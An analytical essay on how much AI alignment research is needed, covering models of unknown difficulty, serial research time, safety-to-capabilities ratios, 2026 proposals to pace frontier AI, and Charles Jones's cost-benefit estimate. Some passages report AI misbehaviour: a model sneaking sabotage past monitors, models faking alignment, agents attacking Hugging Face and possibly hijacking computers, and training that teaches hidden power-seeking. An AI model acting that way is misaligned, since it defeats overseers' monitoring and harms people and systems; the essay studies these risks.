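Solving the formula for effort gives the amount of safety work needed for a chosen level of risk. An even chance of success takes about 3,200 researcher-years, and a 90% chance takes about 50,000. Starting from 1,000 researcher-years, a field of 600 people would reach the first total in under four years and the second in about 80. If the whole range of possible difficulties were ten times higher, both totals would be too. This calculation is the clearest form of the difficulty rule, and it requires a tolerable level of risk as well as an estimate of difficulty.

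Alignment may also turn out to be many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt shows that a field can still have roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. In one of his simulations, a field works in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. It solves 16 with the first 200 units of work and 58 with the first 1,000. Another unit is then worth about a quarter as much as it was at 200, close to the fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and many alignment researchers think this is true of alignment. He recommends the single-problem model for such cases.

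### Where the difficulty might lie

People who work on alignment usually describe its difficulty by what would solve it rather than in researcher-years. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as training on human preferences are largely sufficient, and the main risks come from misuse and from economic and geopolitical upheaval. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and so should not build one.

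Anthropic expected its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic scenario, it might shift some effort to helping policymakers. In the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to "sound the alarm". It also described a nearly pessimistic scenario, in which the world might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

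Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, returned to the question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from an internal document. He gave his own view, not Anthropic's. He used a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, and P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. Hubinger thought the models of the time were pretty well aligned, but that alignment might still be as hard as Apollo, or even close to P versus NP.

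Hubinger's reason was that the hard parts had not arrived yet. At the start of 2024, he had given a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would make models catastrophically misaligned, the lowest of his estimates. After two years of evidence, he lowered it to 1–5%. He had given a 20–25% chance that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, would teach models to seek resources and power and to hide that they were doing so. Developers had barely started such training, so he had learned little about that danger.

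He also thought that people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts. That view looks less secure now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get sabotage past its monitors, although the tests pushed it to try.

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turned Olah's idea into a more detailed scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world's situation). The table uses the groupings from *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up.

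| Levels | What would be enough | What this implies for effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Good behaviour by default, or careful training on feedback from people and other AIs | Shift resources towards misuse, economic effects and geopolitics |
| 4–7 | Ways to supervise work that people can't check, tools for reading a model's internal processes, or dangerous experiments on systems that people can still contain | Push much harder on alignment, and make sure the leading projects have time to use the results |
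| 8–10 | Theory that predicts failures in advance, a replacement for deep learning, or nothing at all | Work on theory, and gather evidence that would persuade people to stop |

The levels only rank difficulty. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, and the follow-up argues that the resources needed to make progress and to check whether a technique worked rise steeply with the level. But it is easy to invent a conversion to researcher-years. If the nine soluble levels are equally likely, and each needs about 2.2 times the total researcher-years of the one before, the result is the log-uniform belief from 100 to 100,000. If each level multiplied the total by ten, the range would run to 100 billion researcher-years, and a doubling would add only about three percentage points.

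Some people think certain levels of difficulty are more likely than others. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* sketches the stated view of many AI laboratories as a peak at the easy levels with a small chance of extreme difficulty, and the view of many people who want a pause as a peak at the hard end. Some alignment researchers' beliefs have two peaks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance that the problem needs between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, a 10% chance that it needs between 1,000 and 10,000, and a 45% chance that it needs between 10,000 and 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then adds three percentage points to the chance that the work is enough, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds almost 14. This person would see little value in a modest increase in safety work but a lot in a very large one.

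Much of the argument for the hard end of the scale comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He thinks this is likely to break many of the alignment properties the system had before, and that current research neglects the problem. He has said he is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the parts that matter most, not because the problem is extraordinarily difficult in purely technical terms.

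If he is right, adding up researcher-years is misleading. Suppose the field does 2,000 researcher-years of work, but 95% of it goes to techniques that fail at the turn. Then only 100 researcher-years count, and the chance of success in the first table falls from 43% to nothing. Redirecting a tenth of the staff would help more than hiring another tenth with the same interests. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that resources differ, but he thinks accounting for this would not change expectations much. That seems to understate the problem in a field whose members disagree about which work is relevant at all.

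### When a harder problem deserves less work

The harder alignment is, the more total work is needed to reach a given level of confidence, but greater difficulty does not necessarily make adding a few more people more valuable. Suppose safety researchers will complete 1,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous systems arrive, and a donor could pay for 1,000 more.

| Work the problem may need (researcher-years) | Chance with 1,000 | Chance with 2,000 | Gain in points |
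|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 to 10,000 | 67% | 77% | 10 |
| 100 to 100,000 | 33% | 43% | 10 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 to 100 million | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The donor's money achieves nothing if the problem is very easy or very hard. It achieves the same amount in each of the three middle rows, even though the problem is a hundred times harder in the fourth row than in the second. A donor who switched from the belief in the second row to the one in the fourth would have good reason to be much more frightened, but in this model the extra work would be no more valuable.

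The donor's money would matter most if the problem were known to need between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years, because the extra work would then raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against treating this as the usual case. Someone whose best guess is 1,500 researcher-years may think the money will decide the outcome, while someone whose best guess is 5,000 may think it useless. Given a realistic range of difficulties, the money raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in either case.

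Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, reached a related conclusion about money. He estimated the benefit of each extra dollar as

pB / (R × ln(y/z)),

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is spending to date, and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y. For fusion, he took a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times the total so far. Each extra dollar then returns about $22.

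In Cotton-Barratt's estimate, the return depends more on the chance of success than on the amount of work required. If the 50% chance required 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the return would fall only to about $11. If the chance of success fell to 1%, the return would fall to 43 cents. He gives a perpetual motion machine as an example of a problem that is probably impossible, and sending people to other stars as one that is certainly too hard to solve soon. For most other problems, he thinks uncertainty about the amount of work changes the answer by a factor of ten at most.

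His formula does not show that extra work on easy problems has little value, because fusion is useful as soon as it works. But finishing an alignment method for superintelligence five years before anyone can build a superintelligence may gain little over finishing it one year before. Extra work on an easy alignment problem is therefore worth little if other people will finish in time anyway.

The box model also assumes that the problem can be solved. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible, and otherwise it needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. The chance that it is impossible rises to 27% after 1,000 researcher-years without success, and to 43% after 10,000. But between those two points, the chance that doubling the total effort will bring success rises from 11% to 17%, because failure has ruled out the easier possibilities. A researcher can therefore reasonably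 become more eager to continue even while growing more doubtful that the problem can be solved.

Very hard problems can still deserve more effort if the increase is large enough. In the last row of the table, 2,000 researcher-years give almost no chance of success, but a million would give one chance in three. What counts as intermediate difficulty depends on how much work is available, so someone who believes the problem is this hard could reasonably want a programme hundreds of times larger than today's, or a halt long enough to carry one out. That person would have little reason to want only a 20% larger safety budget.

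### Whether the target stays still

Newer models may need more advanced techniques. Martin guessed in 2023 that GPT-4 required techniques between levels 2 and 3, which was also what developers could do, and that GPT-4.5 might require level 5. He suggested that alignment could be seen as keeping the best available techniques ahead of what the best models require. In that case the required work rises with capability, as on Cotton-Barratt's later curves, so the amount of safety effort needed depends partly on capabilities effort.

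Defenders of a fixed target can answer by setting the goal of aligning one system. Martin's scale is about aligning an AI that can reduce the danger from all the others, for example by strengthening computer security or doing alignment research. He cites Jan Leike and colleagues, who know of no alignment method that would work for arbitrarily powerful systems but think people only need one that works well enough for a system that can automate alignment research. Human researchers would then have a finite job, even if the AI had to continue alignment research indefinitely.

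This works only if people can agree on how capable that system must be. According to the follow-up, people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to think the protective system must be very powerful, because they expect other developers to release dangerous systems. Hubinger supports automating the research but doesn't want to leave the hard parts to automated researchers. Aligning those researchers might require solving some of the hard parts first, and in a race there might be too little time at the end.

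Capabilities researchers also influence the difficulty through the kind of system they build, so their choices can affect the amount of safety work required even if their number doesn't. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that agents made of several connected language models, whose decisions are easier to follow, may be easier to align than one large model trained end to end. A thousand more capabilities researchers who improved the first kind of system would leave the alignment problem as it was, but ten who made the second kind dominant could make it harder.

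Capabilities may determine when safety researchers can start. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that methods such as having AIs debate each other work only with large models. On this view, capabilities work helps solve a problem of fixed difficulty, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing so. As a partial workaround, Hubinger proposes training misaligned models on purpose and studying them before the same failures arise by accident. He thought this was becoming possible for misalignment caused by training on long real-world tasks.

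### Knowing when to stop

In the impossibility example, researchers learned something from each failure because they would have recognised success. Cotton-Barratt states that being able to recognise success is a condition for updating, and alignment may not meet it. Anthropic warned that if models began to pass even very hard tests, the world could be in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic, where the models only pretend to be aligned.

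Suppose the two scenarios are equally likely at first and a model has a 95% chance of passing in either. When it passes, the odds are still even, and nobody knows whether to stop or to do another 50,000 researcher-years of work. If a better test catches half of the deceptive models that would have passed, a pass raises the chance of the optimistic scenario to 67%. This is why Anthropic put so much hope in reverse-engineering neural networks, since it thought telling the two scenarios apart would be very difficult that way and nearly impossible by other means. Some safety effort should therefore go into finding out how difficult the problem is, even if that work doesn't directly make any system safer.

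Safety work can also do harm when people don't recognise that a solution is inadequate, which the formula doesn't allow for. Martin points out that a technique too weak for the problem can still make systems look aligned and sell better. Olah's advice was to work on whatever lies just beyond current practice and wouldn't otherwise happen. According to the follow-up, this is sensible for people who expect an easy or moderate problem, but people who expect a very hard one may do better to start with techniques for that case, since companies will perfect the easy techniques anyway. The exception is easy techniques that the harder ones build on.

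Defenders of the fixed-difficulty view can use it without knowing the exact target, but they should be careful with estimates that depend heavily on the top of the range. If the top is a million researcher-years instead of 100,000, doubling the effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success instead of ten, which is still worth having. But the total needed for a 90% chance rises from 50,000 researcher-years to about 400,000. A funder can therefore decide whether to pay for the next doubling with a very rough idea of the range, but would need to know its upper end far better than anyone does to announce in advance how many researcher-years will be enough.

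## The deadline and work that cannot be hurried

A large field may fail to solve a problem that needs only a modest number of researcher-years, if some of the work takes longer than the time left. Nate Soares gave a hypothetical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four serial chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on these chunks at the same time, but adding more people can't finish any of them in less than 25 years.

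If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers in this example have a year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 researcher-years of the parallel work but also brings AGI forward by two years. Nine-tenths of the alignment work is then done, but 24 years are not enough for the rest. Soares calls losing the two years "a death sentence". Such a project could easily pass Carey's test, because the test adds up contributions and doesn't account for how long each one takes.

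Soares thinks the serial part of alignment is mostly theory, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it with general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have reached without years of rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, who learn the flawed ideas young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of such rethinking, five years won't be enough however many people join. Studying how current models behave is more parallel, since thousands of people can do it at once. Hiring more theorists improves the odds that one of them has the right idea, but that person will still need years to work it out.

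One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can work much faster when they have to, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that many engineers can help once somebody does.

Another commenter doubted that a full theory is necessary and hoped, as Jan Leike and colleagues do, that AI could help with the research. That would make the serial part much shorter, but the commenter said it would probably require companies to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

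### When to do which work

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs reasons to start early, such as serial work, against reasons to wait. The main reason to wait is what Ord, a philosopher, calls nearsightedness. People know less about a danger the further away it is, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety might discover that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

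He gives four reasons to work early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early. Some work brings in more workers, so an hour spent building a movement early might lead to a hundred hours of work later. The fourth reason is serial depth, his name for the problem in Soares's example.

In 2014, the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher expected it by 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord recommended building up people, money and influence first and leaving most of the specialist research for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether the risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

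The same reasoning leads to different advice when the deadline is close. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 gains little from a movement that needs twenty years to turn one hour of work into a hundred, and nearsightedness is a smaller problem when the deadline is four years away. That person should mostly do technical research now. Someone who still expects human-level AI in 2050 has more reason to follow Ord's original advice.

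Ord was least certain about serial depth, the time taken by the longest chain of steps in alignment research that must be done in order. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, while Soares thought even 25 years was optimistic. Neither offers a way to measure serial depth. If the chain takes two years, bringing AGI forward from 26 years away to 24 does little harm. If it takes 25, hiring more researchers won't get the work done by 2030.

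### How a deadline turns difficulty into a ratio

A short derivation, which neither Soares nor Ord gives, connects the deadline to the rules about ratios and difficulty. Suppose dangerous systems will exist once the world has done a fixed amount of capabilities work, C*. If capabilities researchers do c units of work a year, the time left is C*/c. Safety researchers who do s units a year will by then have done

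s × C*/c = C* × (s/c).

So the total depends on the two rates only through their ratio. If the safety problem needs D units of work, the safety researchers finish in time when

s/c ≥ D/C*.

A problem of fixed difficulty therefore requires a fixed ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. Suppose the problem takes 6,000 researcher-years of safety work to solve (D), and the deadline arrives after 60,000 researcher-years of capabilities work (C*). The required ratio is then 1 to 10. With 6,000 capabilities researchers, the deadline is ten years away and 600 safety researchers are enough. If the capabilities staff doubles, the deadline moves to five years, as it did for the imaginary laboratory, and the safety staff must double to 1,200.

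This ratio rule differs from a flat third. In the formula that can justify a third, the difficulty of the problem cancels out, but here a problem twice as hard needs twice the ratio. Anyone who uses this derivation to defend a particular percentage has to estimate both D and C*.

It also follows that halving capabilities work is as good for safety as doubling safety work. People who would struggle to find another 600 good safety researchers might prefer to slow capabilities work.

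### Where the ratio breaks down

The derivation assumes that twice as many people get twice as much done. Suppose instead that safety output grows as s to the power 0.4 and capabilities progress as c to the power 0.6. The safety output by the deadline is then

C* × s^0.4 / c^0.6.

Doubling both s and c multiplies this by 2^0.4/2^0.6, or about 0.87, so safety output by the deadline falls 13% even though the ratio of s to c is unchanged. To avoid the loss, safety effort has to grow by a factor of 2.8 whenever capabilities effort doubles. If capabilities effort grows tenfold, safety effort has to grow about 32-fold, so the ratio more than triples.

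These exponents are only an illustration. A constant ratio is enough if the two exponents are equal, and more than enough if the safety exponent is larger. Serial work is a reason to expect the safety exponent to be smaller. In the extreme case it is zero, and adding safety researchers makes no difference. Suppose one step of the safety work takes 25 years and C* is 60,000 researcher-years. Under the simpler assumption that capabilities progress is proportional to staff, there can be at most 2,400 capabilities researchers for that step to finish in time.

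Capabilities research has diminishing returns too. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas showing that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If extra capabilities effort brings the deadline forward only a little, a constant ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort works better. But the same article quotes a guess by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI. If so, the deadline can come closer while the number of capabilities researchers stays the same, and a fixed staffing ratio wouldn't add any safety researchers in response.

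Capabilities researchers may not control the date at all. If it depends on chip production, and factories need ten years to make enough chips, the 6,000 researcher-years of safety work require 600 people whether there are 6,000 capabilities researchers or 60,000. A more efficient learning algorithm would instead reduce C*. If C* fell from 60,000 to 30,000, the required ratio would double, and the capabilities work already done would be a larger fraction of the total needed to reach danger.

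When a laboratory has rivals, its own ratio no longer determines the deadline, because the c in the derivation is everybody's capabilities work. Suppose ten equal laboratories share their results and dangerous systems are ten years away. If one laboratory halves its capabilities work, the world's total falls by 5%, which delays the deadline by about six months. If the laboratories keep their results secret and a rival is ahead, the same cut does not delay the deadline at all.

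Some safety work can't begin until stronger models exist. Suppose that 2,000 of the 6,000 researcher-years need models that appear only when 90% of the capabilities work is complete. At a ratio of 1 to 10, the 600 safety researchers then have one year left and can do only 600 of the 2,000. Finishing on time would take 2,000 researchers in that final year, and the existing 600 would finish two years and four months late. In the earlier years, some of them would have had nothing useful to do.

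One commenter on Soares's note thought the important period was the one between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of its length was worth about 0.5–1% of the future. Another replied that its length would probably be negative, since people would build superintelligence before they understood it. If the first commenter is right, a year's delay shortly before superintelligence is worth much more than a year's delay now. But competition is also likely to be fiercest then, so a delay may be hardest to get.

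### Proposals from 2026 to buy time

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They write that society might need the extra time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They don't say how much time or ask anyone to slow down yet.

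OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count, the signers included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though a disproportionate number were senior. People who disagree about the danger could easily sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he didn't know whether or when anyone would have to slow AI development, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing it. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow development, but it shows little about when they would use it.

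Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to advance alignment. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

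According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the time to run AI systems more carefully, align them, understand their inner workings, and test them. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Companies would keep training models. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

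The AI Futures Project wants superintelligence delayed by about ten years. In Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026), it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, while people continue to use the existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, developers may raise AI only to the level of top human experts. They then keep it there until 2039 while researchers perfect ways to train honest AI and verify that it is safe.

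According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the decade would serve to spread power over the technology widely and keep the whole process reversible, as well as to work on alignment. So even someone who thinks alignment needs only two years could favour a longer delay.

What these delays are worth depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. Suppose 600 safety researchers start with 1,000 researcher-years of finished work and have until 2030. They will reach 3,400. Amodei's one or two extra years would bring that to 4,000 or 4,600, and a delay until 2040 would bring it to 9,400. If the problem needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a log-uniform belief, the chance of finishing rises from 51% to 53% or 55% with Amodei's delay, and to 66% with the longer one. (The calculation is not in either proposal, and it assumes that the field stays the same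 size.)

Amodei expects more from his delay than two to four percentage points. He could be right if the extra years come when models are strong enough to study but not yet dangerous, as in the example where 600 people needed another two years and four months. He also seems to think the problem is easier than the calculation assumes. thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful operation and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable.

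Others want a much longer delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. This commenter prefers Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years, and would use that time to make people more intelligent. A Plan A author replied that substantially raising everyone's intelligence would be very unlikely even in 60 years, but another comment from the authors' side called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. In Soares's example, where the serial work takes 25 years from the start, neither Amodei's delay nor Plan A's would be long enough.

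### Would rivals catch up?

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez adds that, since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Because of this problem, all three proposals call for governments to get involved or for companies to act together.

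But governments compete too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Amodei proposes to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by protecting American models from theft and copying. American companies could then slow down without being overtaken, but only for as long as their lead lasts. If China is eight months behind and doesn't slow down, a two-year delay would use up the lead with sixteen months still to go. The restrictions may also make China less willing to cooperate, although in his November essay Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

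Plan A avoids that problem by starting with an agreement between the two countries, which is much harder to get. Semafor's *View* said the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics and greed. Compliance is also difficult to verify. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a country could exceed a limit on the rate of progress and nobody could prove it. A halt to all large training runs would be easier to check, so milder proposals may be harder to enforce.

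A treaty that limits computing power might also fail because of better algorithms. One critic of Plan A expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan's defenders replied that it includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Under Plan A all AI research would be public, but the critic wants to restrict what researchers can tell one another. Defenders objected that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that if only the American and Chinese governments had the efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, but still thought secrecy would gain time.

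### The cost of waiting

Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, so he knows how much harm a delay of a year or two can do. Fist and Khan likewise warn, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, that slowing AI could delay new cures. They recommend preparing now for a slowdown, with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. They think good preparation might even let AI progress faster and spread more widely than it does today.

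Rodriguez replies that today's models could still transform science and medicine, and that people could go on using them during a slowdown. Plan A would allow much more than today's models. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. But this forecast is part of an optimistic plan, and even if it came true, it wouldn't help a patient whose disease only superintelligence could cure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks opponents of restraint to consider the scenarios in which, without more time for alignment research, AI kills or disempowers everyone. In those scenarios, going faster wouldn't deliver the cures either. Someone who thinks such scenarios are very unlikely will see the delay as mostly harmful.

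The extra time could also be wasted. Amodei says this was his objection to a pause in 2023, when studying the alignment of such weak models felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" of insight. But a company could still spend the extra year on products, and the letter's signers don't commit anyone to more safety research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could at least check what a company does with the time. thezvi argues that laboratories should shift staff and money to alignment in any case, because they invest far too little in it. That would also make each year of delay more valuable, since 1,200 researchers get more out of an extra year than 600 do if the work can be done in parallel.

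The nearsightedness Ord describes is a reason to worry that safety work done during a delay will become obsolete. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, already works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor. Research on models close to the dangerous ones is less likely to become obsolete, which is an argument for saving any delay until such models exist. The theory Soares cares about may also last longer, since a better understanding of goals and minds should apply to more than one design. But theorists who need 25 years have to start before those models exist.

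## Charles Jones's cost-benefit estimate of safety spending

Slowing down or hiring safety researchers uses money that people could spend on other things. Economists have a standard method for deciding how much to give up for safety, which governments use when they write safety and environmental regulations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to the chance that AI kills everyone. His study puts numbers on the next-dollar rule. His answer depends on how large the risk is, how effectively spending reduces it, how soon the danger arrives and what lives are worth, but not on capabilities spending.

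The model's numbers come from his March 2025 working paper, and his August slides use the same ones. The published chapter keeps the main claim, that most of the cases he considered justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, but places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade.

Jones begins with Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But he admits there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid, so the comparison only suggests an order of magnitude for spending on AI safety.

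His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). If the danger arrives within twenty years, it would be worth spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it, provided the money removes the whole risk.

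### The model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x. The danger comes once, after T years, and the person either dies or goes on living in safety. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction that remains after spending x, V is the value of life afterwards, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. At the best x, one more dollar of safety adds exactly as much as one less dollar of consumption takes away. Rearranging that condition gives

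s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01 for η and assumes a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

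For a more exact answer he has to say how the risk falls as spending rises. In a form equivalent to his equation, the risk after people have spent n years' worth of GDP is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ].

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and ξ is how much of that removable part disappears when people spend one full year's GDP. Jones's baseline is a risk of 1%, with φ and ξ both at one half. The first year's worth of GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5%.

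In the baseline the danger is ten years away. A 40-year-old will then have 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, which after discounting is about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 1% risk is worth 1% of that, or 1.2 years of GDP (the model treats GDP and consumption as the same). Money can remove only half the risk, so the willingness to pay is 0.6 years of GDP. A rough version of the solution is

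s ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 40%.

Jones points out that this is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact solution is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. With half the initial risk, the approximation gives 10% and the exact solution gives 8.3%.

The results for other assumptions, with one change from the baseline at a time, are:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
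|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

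The best share of GDP to spend on safety is higher when spending is moderately effective than when it is very effective or hardly effective at all. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, a smaller share is enough. The best share falls to zero if that spending would remove less than about 15% (a threshold calculated from his equation). Cotton-Barratt's formula produced the same pattern for a donor, whose money achieved the most at intermediate difficulty.

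Jones gives a general condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

The baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the spending is a fifth as effective, or if a fifth as much of the risk can be removed, the value falls to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

### Ten million runs

Nobody knows any of these quantities well, so Jones solved the model ten million times with values drawn uniformly at random from set ranges. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0% to 100%, and the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0% to 99%. A life was worth between $5 million and $15 million, and the danger was 5 to 20 years away. He then repeated the exercise with some concern for future people, and again with an initial risk of up to 10%.

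| | Baseline ranges | One future generation counts | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the baseline ranges, Jones puts no value on people not yet alive. In the second column, he adds a future population only as large as today's, and the average more than doubles. Counting trillions of future people would give a far more extreme answer. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments cannot base policy on such counts, because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Like Jones, they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

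### Ten years of costs

Jones's baseline answer, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, conflicts with his own estimate of what safety is worth. He values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP. The spending would remove only two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years of GDP, but would cost 1.58 years of GDP.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of time units. The equation includes the effect of ten years of safety spending, but on the cost side it includes the lost satisfaction from only one year of lower consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, T drops out of the zero-spending condition, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The baseline value is then 0.3 instead of 3, so the best spending is zero. (This check and the corrected figures that follow are not in Jones's paper.)

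Counting lives leads to the same conclusion. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so under the baseline assumptions the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by roughly one in nine million. Among 340 million Americans, that saves 38 lives on average. Each life saved costs $26 million, while Jones values a life at $10 million or less.

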